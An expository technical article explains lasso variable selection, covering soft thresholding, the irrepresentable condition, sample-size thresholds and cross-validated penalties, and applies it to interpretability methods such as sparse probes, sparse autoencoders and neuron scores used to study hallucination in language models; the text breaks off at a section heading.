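# Lasso Variable Selection and Its Lessons for Interpreting Neural Networks

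## Choosing variables in regression and in neural networks

The lasso is a regression method, which means it fits a formula that predicts one quantity from many others. Unlike older methods, it gives most of the candidate inputs a coefficient of exactly zero, so the formula uses only a few of them. Tibshirani (1996) introduced it in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. The name is short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Geneticists came to use it heavily because one experiment can measure thousands of genes and a biologist can follow up only a few.

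Researchers now use the same penalty in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. A large language model has millions of internal units, and researchers want to know which of them matter when, for instance, the model makes up a fact. The lasso gives them a short list too. Statisticians spent about two decades working out when such lists can be trusted, and part of the difficulty was defining what a list was supposed to contain.

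### The lasso

Suppose a study has $n$ observations, each with a response $y$ and $p$ predictors. The linear model assumes that

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is a table with one row per observation and one column per predictor, $\beta$ holds the unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The support is the set of predictors whose true coefficients are not zero. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, which works well when $n$ is much larger than $p$.

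Least squares has no unique solution when $p$ exceeds $n$. Suppose there is one observation with response 6 and two predictors, both equal to 1. Any two coefficients that add up to 6 fit perfectly, including (6, 0), (0, 6), (3, 3) and (100, −94), so the data cannot determine which pair is right. This problem is common in genomics. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) describes typical gene-expression studies with tens of samples and tens of thousands of genes.

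The way out is an assumption, sparsity: only a few of the true coefficients differ from zero. Given sparsity, one could in principle try every small subset of predictors and keep the best. But there are more than $10^{31}$ ways to choose ten genes out of 6,000. The lasso replaces the search with a penalty and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|.$$

The first term measures misfit, and the second penalises the size of the coefficients, with strength λ. Tibshirani originally posed the equivalent problem of minimising the squared error while the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most $t$. Analysts normally rescale all predictors to equal variance first, since otherwise changing a predictor's units would change how heavily its coefficient is penalised.

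Why this produces exact zeros is easiest to see with a single predictor. Let $z$ be its least-squares estimate. The lasso then looks for the θ that minimises

$$\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2 + \lambda|\theta|.$$

Say $z$ is positive, and start at θ = 0. A tiny step upward improves the fit at a rate of $z$ and costs λ. If $z$ is below λ the step does not pay, and θ stays at zero. If $z$ is above λ it does pay, and continues to pay until the remaining gain, $z - \theta$, has fallen to λ. Negative estimates mirror this, so the solution is

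$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z|-\lambda,\,0),$$

a rule that statisticians call soft thresholding. With λ = 1, an estimate of 3 becomes 2 and an estimate of 0.4 becomes 0.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalises squares instead. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ and λ = 1 it halves every estimate: 3 becomes 1.5, and 0.4 becomes 0.2. Nothing reaches zero, because the first small step away from zero costs almost nothing. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, describe the difference in terms of force: the ridge penalty pulls on a coefficient in proportion to its size, the lasso penalty pulls equally hard on all that are not zero. (They leave out the factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which halves the threshold for the same penalty constant. Values of λ from two papers are often not comparable.)

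If the predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso applies soft thresholding to each coefficient separately. If they are correlated, a standard algorithm called coordinate descent applies the same rule repeatedly. It holds all coefficients but one fixed, fits that one to the part of the response that the other predictors leave unexplained, and soft-thresholds the result. It then moves to the next coefficient and keeps cycling through them until the coefficients stop changing. For a yes-or-no response, the lasso uses the logistic loss to measure misfit and keeps the same penalty.

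An analyst usually computes the fit for a range of λ values. When λ is high enough, every coefficient is zero, and as λ falls, predictors enter the model one at a time. Hesterberg and colleagues show this with ten baseline measurements from 442 diabetes patients. Body mass index and one blood-serum measurement enter first, then blood pressure.

### Prediction, estimation and selection

Tibshirani's example used prostate cancer data with eight clinical measures as predictors. The lasso kept three of them: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. This selection doesn't by itself show that these three matter and the other five don't. When Tibshirani refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data, the middle 90% of the coefficients for prostate weight included zero.

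A lasso can be fitted for prediction, estimation or selection. Prediction means getting $y$ right for new cases, estimation means getting the coefficients close to their true values, and selection means recovering the support. A fit can do well at prediction and badly at selection.

Efron (2020) argues in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* that prediction is easier than estimation or attribution, his word for judging individual predictors. For example, when the centre of a normal distribution is estimated from 25 draws, the median's squared error is 57% larger than the mean's. When the same two estimates are used to predict a 26th draw, the median's squared error is only 2% larger, because most of the error comes from variation in the new draw itself, which neither estimate can reduce.

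A model can predict accurately without identifying the variables that matter. Efron took gene-expression data on 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without, covering 6,033 genes. He trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on half the men. It used 348 genes and misclassified one of the other 51 men. Efron deleted all 348 genes and trained a new forest, which used 364 other genes and made no errors. After he deleted those too, a third forest made one error. The accuracy of the first forest was therefore no evidence that its 348 genes were the ones that mattered. This redundancy comes from the data, in which a great many genes are weakly related to the disease, so a lasso fitted to the same data would also have many possible sets of genes to choose from.

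In the lasso, choosing λ for prediction can conflict with choosing it to find the relevant predictors. Hesterberg and colleagues explain that when most predictors are irrelevant, finding the true set takes a large λ, which also shrinks the relevant coefficients so much that predictions suffer. The λ that predicts best is therefore smaller, and it lets in irrelevant predictors with small coefficients. These barely affect the predictions but make the selected set much less accurate. Analysts commonly pick λ by how well the model predicts held-out data, so if they then treat the selected predictors as the true set, they are relying on a λ tuned for prediction. Even a well-chosen λ may not recover the true set, because recovery also depends on the irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the relevant predictors can approximate an irrelevant one.

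### Neurons, concepts and directions

In a neural network the candidate predictors are internal activations. Today's language models are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector of numbers, the residual stream. Layer after layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLP layers, work on each token separately, and in most recent models they compute

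$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad h = W_{\text{down}}z.$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, σ a fixed nonlinear function, ⊙ entry-by-entry multiplication, and $h$ the layer's output. A neuron is one coordinate $z_j$ of the middle vector. It adds to the output its activation times one fixed vector, its column $w_j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The output is exactly the sum of all the $z_j w_j$, and anyone with the weights can compute every term.

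People who interpret neural networks want to find concepts. A concept is a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is in French" or "this is Python code". Researchers usually call concepts "features", but machine learning also uses that word for any predictor. Many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection, rather than to one concept each, as researchers once hoped. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

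Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore work with directions. On their account an activation vector $a$ is a weighted sum,

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the input and $d_i$ is the direction that stands for it. A direction can coincide with a neuron but need not. In a feed-forward layer the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which gives concepts some reason to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such special coordinates, and one could rotate it without changing what the network computes.

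Superposition is when the sum contains more concepts than the vector has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, but in high dimensions a huge number can come close, and the overlaps rarely matter if few concepts are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five artificial concepts through two dimensions. When the concepts were usually active, a network kept the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlaps cause interference. In a regular pentagon, one fully active concept makes each of its two neighbours look about 31% active until a nonlinearity filters this out.

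Researchers dispute whether real networks do this on a large scale. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known early example, the image model InceptionV1. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are good units of study after all. The tools that researchers built in the meantime are useful to both sides.

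One is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, typically with the formula

$$\Pr(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta^\top a+b)}}.$$

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients, so it can use only a few neurons. The lasso penalty is one of several ways to choose which ones.

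The other is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a small number of active parts. In its basic form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = Df + b,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$. Each entry of $f$ is a latent. Each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than dimensions, in the hope that each will match one concept. Training also has to limit the length of the columns, since tiny latents with very long columns would otherwise make the penalty meaningless. (Statisticians standardise their predictors for the same reason.)

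### A score for a neuron's contribution

A neuron's raw activation is a poor measure of its effect, because its output vector $w_j$ may be long or short. Several studies of hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, therefore use a score called CETT ("cumulative errors of tail truncation") as the predictor. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced CETT to measure the error caused by skipping weak neurons to save computation. It is the length of the skipped neurons' summed output divided by the length of the layer's whole output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping the weakest 70% or so of neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2.

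Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, apply the ratio to one neuron at a time:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert z_j w_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{|z_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

They describe the score as the fraction of the information flow that belongs to the neuron, but this is loose because the scores need not sum to one. If a layer has two neurons, one adding (3, 0) and the other (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0), which has length 1. The neurons therefore score 3 and 2, for a total of 5. The score also drops the sign of the activation, and it measures how much a neuron writes but not whether any later layer uses it.

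Not all studies compute the same quantity. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) expands the acronym differently and uses $z_j\lVert w_j\rVert$, which keeps the sign and does not divide by the layer's output. A neuron that stands out in one version may not in the other, particularly when output size varies a lot between layers.

### Two regressions

Interpretability researchers run two quite different regressions with a lasso penalty.

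In labelled selection, the rows are inputs, the columns are neurons or latents, and the response is a label. Gao and colleagues asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Each response gave two rows, one with CETT scores averaged over the answer tokens and one with scores averaged over the remaining tokens. Only the answer rows of false responses were labelled 1. The printed formula reverses this labelling, but the text is clear. They then used a lasso-penalised logistic regression to select from all the neurons in the model.

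That makes 4,000 rows. The number of columns can be far larger. The model in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, or 1.77 million predictors, so $p$ exceeds $n$ by a larger factor than in Efron's data on 102 men and 6,033 genes. But a geneticist who needs more rows has to find more patients, while an interpretability researcher can run the model on more text. The number of rows therefore has no fixed limit, though labeling still takes effort and near-identical prompts add less information than their number suggests.

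The second regression, sparse coding, goes on inside the autoencoder. For a single activation vector $a$ and a given dictionary $D$, the ideal latents would minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert a - Df\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j|f_j|$$

This is the lasso again (leaving out the constant $b$), with $a$ as the response, the dictionary directions as the predictors and the latents $f_j \ge 0$ as the coefficients. The rows are now the coordinates of one vector. If the network's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the dictionary has 65,536 directions, then $n$ stays at 4,096 and $p$ at 65,536, because each new token starts a new regression with its own unknown coefficients instead of adding a row. More text can improve the dictionary, but it can't make any one of these regressions less underdetermined. Signal processing has long dealt with this situation. Hesterberg and colleagues mention basis pursuit,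 a method nearly identical to the lasso, which its inventors designed for dictionaries with more elements than the signal has samples.

Correlation between predictors also means something different in the two cases. In labelled selection, two neurons correlate if they tend to be active on the same inputs, so the correlation can change with the dataset. In sparse coding, correlation depends on the angle between two directions, which is the same for every input. The off-diagonal entries of $D^\top D$ measure these overlaps. In statistical terms, $D^\top D$ is the correlation matrix of the predictors. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the corresponding matrix in Elhage's toy networks the "interference matrix".

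### What the right variables could be

Most theorems about the lasso assume that the linear model is true and concern whether the selected set equals the support. This standard fits labelled selection poorly. Whether an answer about history is false depends on the facts of history, not on a weighted sum of neuron activations plus noise. The textbook model also assumes that the predictors produce the response, but with a probe for French text, the text produces both the label and the activations.

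A weaker standard, conditional association, does not require a linear model. A neuron is conditionally associated with the label if adding its activation to all the others improves the best possible forecast of the label. If the linear model holds, the noise is independent of the predictors, and no predictor is fully determined by the others, then the conditionally associated predictors are exactly the support. Conditional association requires more than a correlation between one predictor and the response. Many gene studies ranked genes by that correlation, which Fan and Lv point out can miss important genes.

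Requiring conditional association can exclude important neurons. If two neurons always fire together, neither adds information once the other is known, so neither qualifies, even if the pair is important. Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones, so a table of activations from all layers contains a lot of this redundancy. Which neurons qualify also depends on the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, which cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people in general if the dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens.

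The third standard is causal use, meaning that changing the neuron changes what the network does. Researchers test this by ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average, or by rescaling. Gao and colleagues multiply the activations of their selected neurons by factors between 0 and 3 and observe the model's answers. Causal use and association can each occur without the other. A neuron may carry information about a concept that no later layer reads, and one of two identical neurons may affect the output while adding no information beyond the other. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats three claims about hallucination neurons as separate: that they detect hallucination, that they control it, and that it is localised in these neurons alone. The first claim is about prediction, so it does not require the list of selected neurons to be correct.

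The first standard is less awkward for sparse coding. If Elhage and colleagues are right that activations are sums of concept directions, then each activation has a true support, the set of concepts whose directions were added to form it. Provided the dictionary contains the right directions, the latents either match that set or they don't. There is no label, so the closest equivalent of conditional association is whether removing a latent worsens the reconstruction even after the other latents readjust. To test causal use, one subtracts $f_j d_j$ from the activation and runs the later layers on the result. A direction can pass the reconstruction test and fail this one, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, including any part that later layers ignore.

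## When the lasso finds the right variables

The lasso can select the wrong predictors even when the linear model is true, only a few coefficients are nonzero and data are unlimited. Whether it does depends mostly on how the predictors are correlated. Statisticians worked this out in 2006, and *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) named the central requirement the irrepresentable condition. It limits how well the relevant predictors can approximate an irrelevant one, taking into account the signs of the relevant predictors' coefficients.

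The goal in this work is selection consistency, meaning that the probability of selecting exactly the support approaches one as the sample size grows. Most of the theorems use a slightly stricter version in which the estimated coefficients must also have the right signs.

### Deriving the condition

Let $r = y - X\hat\beta$ be the residual, the part of the response that the fit leaves unexplained. The argument for a single predictor carries over to many: a coefficient moves away from zero only if the gain in fit exceeds λ, and it stops where the two are equal. At the lasso solution, therefore,

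$$\tfrac1n x_j^\top r = \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j\neq 0, \qquad \left|\tfrac1n x_j^\top r\right| \le \lambda\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j=0.$$

The left-hand side is the covariance between predictor $j$ and the residual. So this covariance equals λ in absolute value for every selected predictor and is at most λ for every dropped one.

Now leave out the noise, and suppose that the lasso has found the right support $S$ with the right signs. Write $C = X^\top X/n$ for the correlation matrix of the standardised predictors, $C_{SS}$ for the block that belongs to the relevant ones, and $C_{jS}$ for the correlations between predictor $j$ and the relevant ones. The first optimality condition, applied to all of $S$ at once, becomes

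$$C_{SS}(\beta_S-\hat\beta_S)=\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_S-\hat\beta_S=\lambda\,C_{SS}^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S).$$

This difference is the shrinkage. Because of it the residual isn't zero, even without noise. It equals $X_S(\beta_S-\hat\beta_S)$, a mixture of the relevant predictors, and an irrelevant predictor that correlates with them can correlate with this mixture too. Its covariance with the residual is $\lambda\,C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)$. The second optimality condition allows at most λ, so λ cancels, and what remains is

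$$\left|C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\right|\le 1 \quad\text{for every irrelevant } j.$$

The entries of $C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ are the coefficients from a regression of the irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones. When each is multiplied by the sign of the matching true coefficient, their sum must not exceed 1 in absolute value. This requirement doesn't depend on the sizes of the true coefficients or on λ, so no choice of λ can fix a violation.

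Zhao and Yu distinguish a weak form of the condition, in which the total is strictly below 1, from a strong form, in which it is at most $1-\eta$ for some fixed positive $\eta$. The weak form can hold while the strong form fails if the total approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The two forms are equivalent when the set of predictors is fixed and the observations are drawn independently.

The derivation also took for granted that each relevant coefficient keeps its sign after shrinkage. That holds if

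$$|\beta_j| > \lambda\left|\left(C_{SS}^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\right)_j\right| \quad\text{for every relevant } j,$$

and with uncorrelated predictors it simply means that every true coefficient exceeds λ. Statisticians call requirements of this kind beta-min conditions. As Gauraha and Parui (2016) note in *Constraints and Conditions*, the irrepresentable condition keeps false predictors out, and a beta-min condition is also necessary to keep the true ones in.

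An analyst can't satisfy the beta-min condition simply by making λ tiny, because the lasso would then select irrelevant predictors that happen to correlate with the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, its covariance with any one predictor is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the largest of $p$ such covariances is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$. λ has to be at least that large to keep irrelevant predictors out, so the lasso cannot reliably detect true coefficients much smaller than that. With 1,000 observations and 348,160 predictors, the limit is about 0.16σ.

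### A worked example

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with variance 1, and let both have a true coefficient of 3. A third predictor has no effect on the response but correlates 0.6 with each of them:

$$x_3 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 + 0.53\,e,$$

where $e$ is independent of everything else. Both signs are positive, so the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the condition fails.

With λ = 0.7 and no noise, a lasso restricted to the two relevant predictors would shrink both coefficients to 2.3 and leave the residual $0.7x_1+0.7x_2$. The covariance of $x_3$ with that residual is 0.84, which is more than λ, so (2.3, 2.3, 0) can't be the solution once $x_3$ is available. The actual solution is (2, 2, 0.5). Its residual, $x_1+x_2-0.5x_3$, has a covariance of exactly 0.7 with each of the three predictors.

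This happens because using $x_3$ reduces the penalty. One unit of $x_3$ replaces 0.6 units each of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the penalty applies to 1 unit instead of 1.2. The fit gets slightly worse because of $e$, but the penalty falls by more.

Lowering λ doesn't remove $x_3$. As λ falls from a high value, $x_3$ is the first predictor to enter, at λ = 3.6. The two relevant predictors enter at λ = 2.1, and the coefficient of $x_3$ is then five-sevenths of λ, so it reaches zero only when λ does. If the true coefficient of $x_2$ is −3 instead, the total becomes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and $x_3$ has no correlation with the residual. The lasso then selects the right variables at any λ below 3, even though the correlations among the predictors are unchanged. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case, with 1,000 observations and weights of ⅔ in place of 0.6. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the lasso selected the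 irrelevant predictor first and never dropped it, but with −2 and 3, it selected the right variables at a suitable λ.

Noise changes this only a little. At any fixed λ below 3.6, the noise averages out as data accumulate, and the probability that the lasso selects $x_3$ approaches one. If λ shrinks as fast as the noise does, whether the lasso selects $x_3$ depends on chance. The algebra in Zhao and Yu's proof implies that, in this example, about half of all datasets have some λ at which the lasso selects exactly the right variables, but the analyst cannot tell whether a given dataset is one of them.

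### High correlation is a different problem

Suppose only one predictor is relevant, and an irrelevant predictor has a correlation of 0.95 with it. The total is 0.95, which is below 1, so the condition holds. It always holds when there is a single relevant predictor, as long as no other predictor is a perfect copy of it. With enough data, the lasso will distinguish the two predictors here. In the worked example, the correlations were only 0.6, yet the lasso would fail no matter how much data it had.

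Much lower correlations can do the same if there are more relevant predictors. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, consider $s$ independent relevant predictors with positive coefficients and one irrelevant predictor that correlates equally with all of them. The condition fails once that correlation exceeds $1/s$. With ten relevant predictors, the threshold is 0.1, and few analysts would notice a correlation of 0.12 in a table.

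| Relevant predictors | Correlation of the irrelevant predictor with each | Total | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | 0.95 | Holds, margin 0.05 |
| Two, independent, same sign | 0.6 | 1.2 | Fails |
| Two, independent, opposite signs | 0.6 | 0 | Holds, margin 1 |
| Ten, independent, same sign | 0.12 | 1.2 | Fails |
| Ten, same sign, correlated 0.5 with one another | 0.5 | 0.91 | Holds, margin 0.09 |

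The last row comes from a design in which all predictors correlate equally. For a common correlation ρ, the total is $s\rho/(1+(s-1)\rho)$, which stays below 1 however close ρ gets to 1. The lasso still does badly in practice. In *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, Fan, Ke and Wang (2016) simulated 100 observations of 200 such predictors, ten of them relevant, and raised ρ from 0 to 0.95. As ρ rose, false predictors entered earlier and the lasso found the exact set of relevant predictors less often. They conclude that there is little hope of recovering the exact set when correlations are high. That is fair for 100 observations, but the condition still holds, though narrowly, so more data would eventually help.

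Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds if correlations decay geometrically with the distance between predictors in some ordering, or if no correlation exceeds a fixed fraction of $1/(2s-1)$. The second guarantee is of little practical use, since the limit is about 0.05 for ten relevant predictors. They also drew random correlation matrices and counted how many met the condition. With 8 predictors and one relevant, all did. With 256 predictors, 19.5% did if 32 were relevant, and none of 1,000 did if 64 were. Each matrix is what one would compute from only as many observations as there are predictors, so it contains a lot of chance correlation, and the percentages don't apply directly to any real dataset. But they do show how quickly the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of relevant predictors grows.

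The size of the margin also predicts how often the lasso succeeds in finite samples. In another simulation, Zhao and Yu generated 100 designs, each with 100 observations and 32 predictors, five of them relevant, and fitted the lasso to 1,000 noisy responses for each design. When the margin was above 0.2, some λ almost always gave the right answer. When the total exceeded 1 by more than 0.3, hardly any run had such a λ.

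### The theorems of 2006

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, reached the condition while working on a different problem. They wanted to draw a graph of many jointly Gaussian variables, linking any two that remain correlated after adjusting for all the others. Their method predicts each variable from the rest with a lasso and links it to the predictors selected. They called their version of the condition neighbourhood stability. Except in borderline cases, it holds if adding a small enough penalty does not change which coefficients are nonzero when the true distribution is known.

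Under this and some further assumptions, they proved that the lasso finds the right set with probability approaching one, even if $p$ grows as any power of $n$. They also proved that if the total exceeds 1 for some irrelevant variable, the probability that the lasso selects no irrelevant variables goes to zero at the penalties their theorem uses.

Zhao and Yu, working independently, treated linear regression in general. They showed that the strong condition is sufficient and the weak one necessary when the number of predictors $p$ is fixed, but proved only sufficiency when $p$ grows. Their theorems allow $p$ to grow almost exponentially with $n$ if the noise is Gaussian, but require it to grow more slowly than $n$ if the noise is assumed only to have finite variance. Zou, in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, derived a necessary condition of the same form and proposed a remedy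 that penalizes each coefficient differently, based on a first estimate of its size.

None of these results gives a number of observations. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, supplied one. For independent Gaussian predictors, $s$ of them relevant, the lasso switches from almost certain failure to almost certain success around

$$n = 2s\log(p-s)+s+1,$$

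provided that λ is suitable and the true coefficients are large enough. Even independent predictors correlate a little by chance in a finite sample, and this accounts for most of the formula. Shrinkage leaves each of the $s$ relevant predictors in the residual with weight λ, so the residual has a standard deviation of about $\lambda\sqrt s$. The chance covariance of one irrelevant predictor with it is about $\lambda\sqrt{s/n}$, and the largest of $p-s$ of them is about $\lambda\sqrt{s/n}\sqrt{2\log(p-s)}$. Keeping that below λ takes more than $2s\log(p-s)$ observations. Wainwright checked the formula by simulation with 128, 256 and 512 predictors, and the success rate rose steeply from zero near the predicted point, more steeply in the larger problems.

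### The threshold for a network

A network with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons has 348,160 neurons. If ten of them were relevant, the formula would give 2 × 10 × 12.76 + 11, or about 266 observations. Doubling the number of neurons in the network would add only 14 observations. The number of relevant neurons matters much more, since a hundred would take about 2,650 observations and a thousand about 26,500. With 4,000 independent rows, the size of the dataset in Gao and colleagues' study of hallucination neurons, there would be enough observations for about 150 relevant neurons.

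Real activations are harder for several reasons, and the most serious is correlation. For correlated Gaussian predictors that satisfy the condition with margin ε, Wainwright's guarantee multiplies the main term of the formula by

$$\theta_u = \frac{C_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2\,C_{\min}},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of all predictors and $C_{\min}$ is the smallest for the relevant ones. (A small $C_{\min}$ means that the relevant predictors nearly duplicate one another.) The ratio is at least 1, so with a margin of 0.05 the factor is at least 400, and 266 observations become more than 100,000. This is an amount that suffices, and the true requirement may be lower. If the condition fails, the theorem doesn't promise success for any number of observations.

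Wainwright assumed a numerical response that is a weighted sum plus Gaussian noise, but a probe usually predicts a yes-or-no label. Fan and colleagues extend the irrepresentable condition to other loss functions by replacing the correlation matrix with the second derivatives of the loss. For logistic regression, this gives the most weight to inputs whose labels are least certain under the true model, so whether the condition holds depends on the sizes of the true coefficients as well as their signs.

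### What survives when the condition fails

In the worked example, the false coefficient was five-sevenths of λ. A larger dataset allows a smaller λ, so this coefficient shrinks towards zero and the true ones approach 3. The estimates therefore become accurate even though the lasso still selects the wrong set of variables.

Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, proved that this happens quite generally. In the simplest version of their theorem the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients is, with high probability, at most a constant times

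$$\sigma^2\,\frac{s\log p}{n}.$$

They replace the irrepresentable condition with the requirement that no small group of predictors is close to linearly dependent. Some requirement like this is necessary, because no method can distinguish two sparse sets of coefficients that give identical predictions. Under their assumptions, the lasso keeps all sufficiently large true coefficients, selects at most a constant multiple of $s$ predictors, and gives small coefficients to any irrelevant predictors it selects.

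Their example is a signal made of two sine waves with nearly the same frequency. The candidate predictors are sine waves of many frequencies, including one halfway between the true two. Even without noise, the lasso selects this middle frequency at every penalty λ. But when noise is low and λ is well chosen, its coefficient is much smaller than those of the true frequencies, so an analyst could remove it by discarding small coefficients.

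Meinshausen and Yu propose this as a general second step and show that it recovers the support if the true coefficients are large enough. Javanmard and Montanari instead refit the selected predictors by ordinary least squares, which undoes the shrinkage, and then keep the $s$ largest coefficients. In their example with ten relevant predictors, this raises the tolerable correlation from about 0.1 to almost 0.32. Analysts rarely know the cutoff that the first method needs to separate true from false coefficients, or the number of relevant predictors that the second method needs.

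Gauraha and Parui give an example with four relevant, uncorrelated predictors and a fifth, irrelevant one that has correlation ρ with each of them. If all the true coefficients are positive, the irrepresentable condition fails from ρ = 0.25 upwards, but the weaker conditions behind the prediction and estimation guarantees still hold for ρ below 0.5. Gauraha and Parui mistakenly include ρ = 0.5 as well. At that value, the fifth predictor is exactly half the sum of the other four. If the four true coefficients all equal 1, a coefficient of 2 on the fifth predictor alone gives perfect predictions with half the penalty. A lasso with a small λ would therefore select the fifth predictor and none of the relevant ones.

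### Penalties tuned for prediction

The λ that predicts best selects irrelevant predictors even if the irrepresentable condition holds comfortably. Analysts usually look for this λ by cross-validation, which averages the prediction error over several splits of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann studied the penalty that cross-validation is meant to estimate, the one with the lowest expected prediction error on new data. In their simple example, one predictor is relevant and a growing number are irrelevant, all uncorrelated with one another. Under the best-predicting penalty, the probability of selecting the wrong set approaches one.

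The λ that gives the best predictions can select mostly irrelevant variables. Suppose there are ten relevant predictors with large coefficients and 10,000 irrelevant ones, all uncorrelated in the sample, so that the lasso soft-thresholds each least-squares estimate separately. Every estimate has the same standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Excluding nearly all the irrelevant predictors requires a λ of about 4.3 standard errors, but this also shrinks all ten relevant coefficients by 4.3 standard errors, and the resulting prediction error grows with the square of the shrinkage. The λ with the smallest expected prediction error is only about 2.6 standard errors. It selects about 85 irrelevant predictors, whose coefficients average a third of a standard error in size. Compared with the larger λ, it halves the prediction error that comes from inaccurate coefficients, but about 90% of the variables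 it selects are irrelevant.

More data doesn't resolve the conflict between estimating coefficients accurately and selecting the right variables. Zou shows that the lasso estimates coefficients at the best possible rate only if λ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the probability of selecting the right set then stays below one. Selecting the right set reliably requires a λ that shrinks more slowly, which makes the estimates less accurate. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) extends the negative result to more kinds of graph, using the λ that cross-validation approaches as data accumulate.

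Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose setting λ based on the risk of false links. They tested this on a simulated graph of 1,000 variables with 600 observations, where their rule gives a penalty of about 5.5 standard errors. It found 1,109 of the 1,747 true links and added only two false ones. Choosing λ for selection can therefore keep false links very rare, though here it missed more than a third of the true ones.

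### Checking the condition in a network

An interpretability researcher can't directly test the irrepresentable condition to check whether a lasso has found the right neurons, because the formula contains the true support and signs, which are what the lasso was supposed to find. Using the selected neurons and their estimated signs instead makes the test nearly useless. Javanmard and Montanari point out that without noise, and for a small enough penalty, the set that the lasso selects always satisfies the inequality because it is the lasso's solution. In the worked example, the lasso selects all three predictors, so no predictor is left outside the set that could violate the condition.

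A simulation would be more informative. The researcher could take the real activations, pick some neurons at random as the support, generate an artificial response from them and see whether the lasso finds them. This would show how often the correlations in that dataset cause errors for supports of a given size. The actual support could still be one of the difficult ones, particularly if relevant neurons correlate more strongly with one another than randomly chosen neurons do.

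Running the model on more text of the same kind makes the estimated correlations more precise but does not lower them, so it can't fix a violation. A researcher can choose different text, which might lower them. For example, two neurons that always fire together on trivia questions may fire separately on other inputs. In sparse coding, only retraining the dictionary would change the correlations.

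An analyst can also remove some of the correlation. Fan and colleagues assume that a few hidden factors cause most of it. They estimate these factors by principal component analysis, subtract the factors' contribution from every predictor, and run the lasso on the remainders, with the factors as additional unpenalized predictors. In their simulations, this recovered the support where the ordinary lasso failed. The method could help with activations if something like the topic of the text or the position of the token drives many neurons, but not with a neuron that closely tracks a few particular others, as $x_3$ does in the worked example.

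## Shrinkage and false selections without correlation

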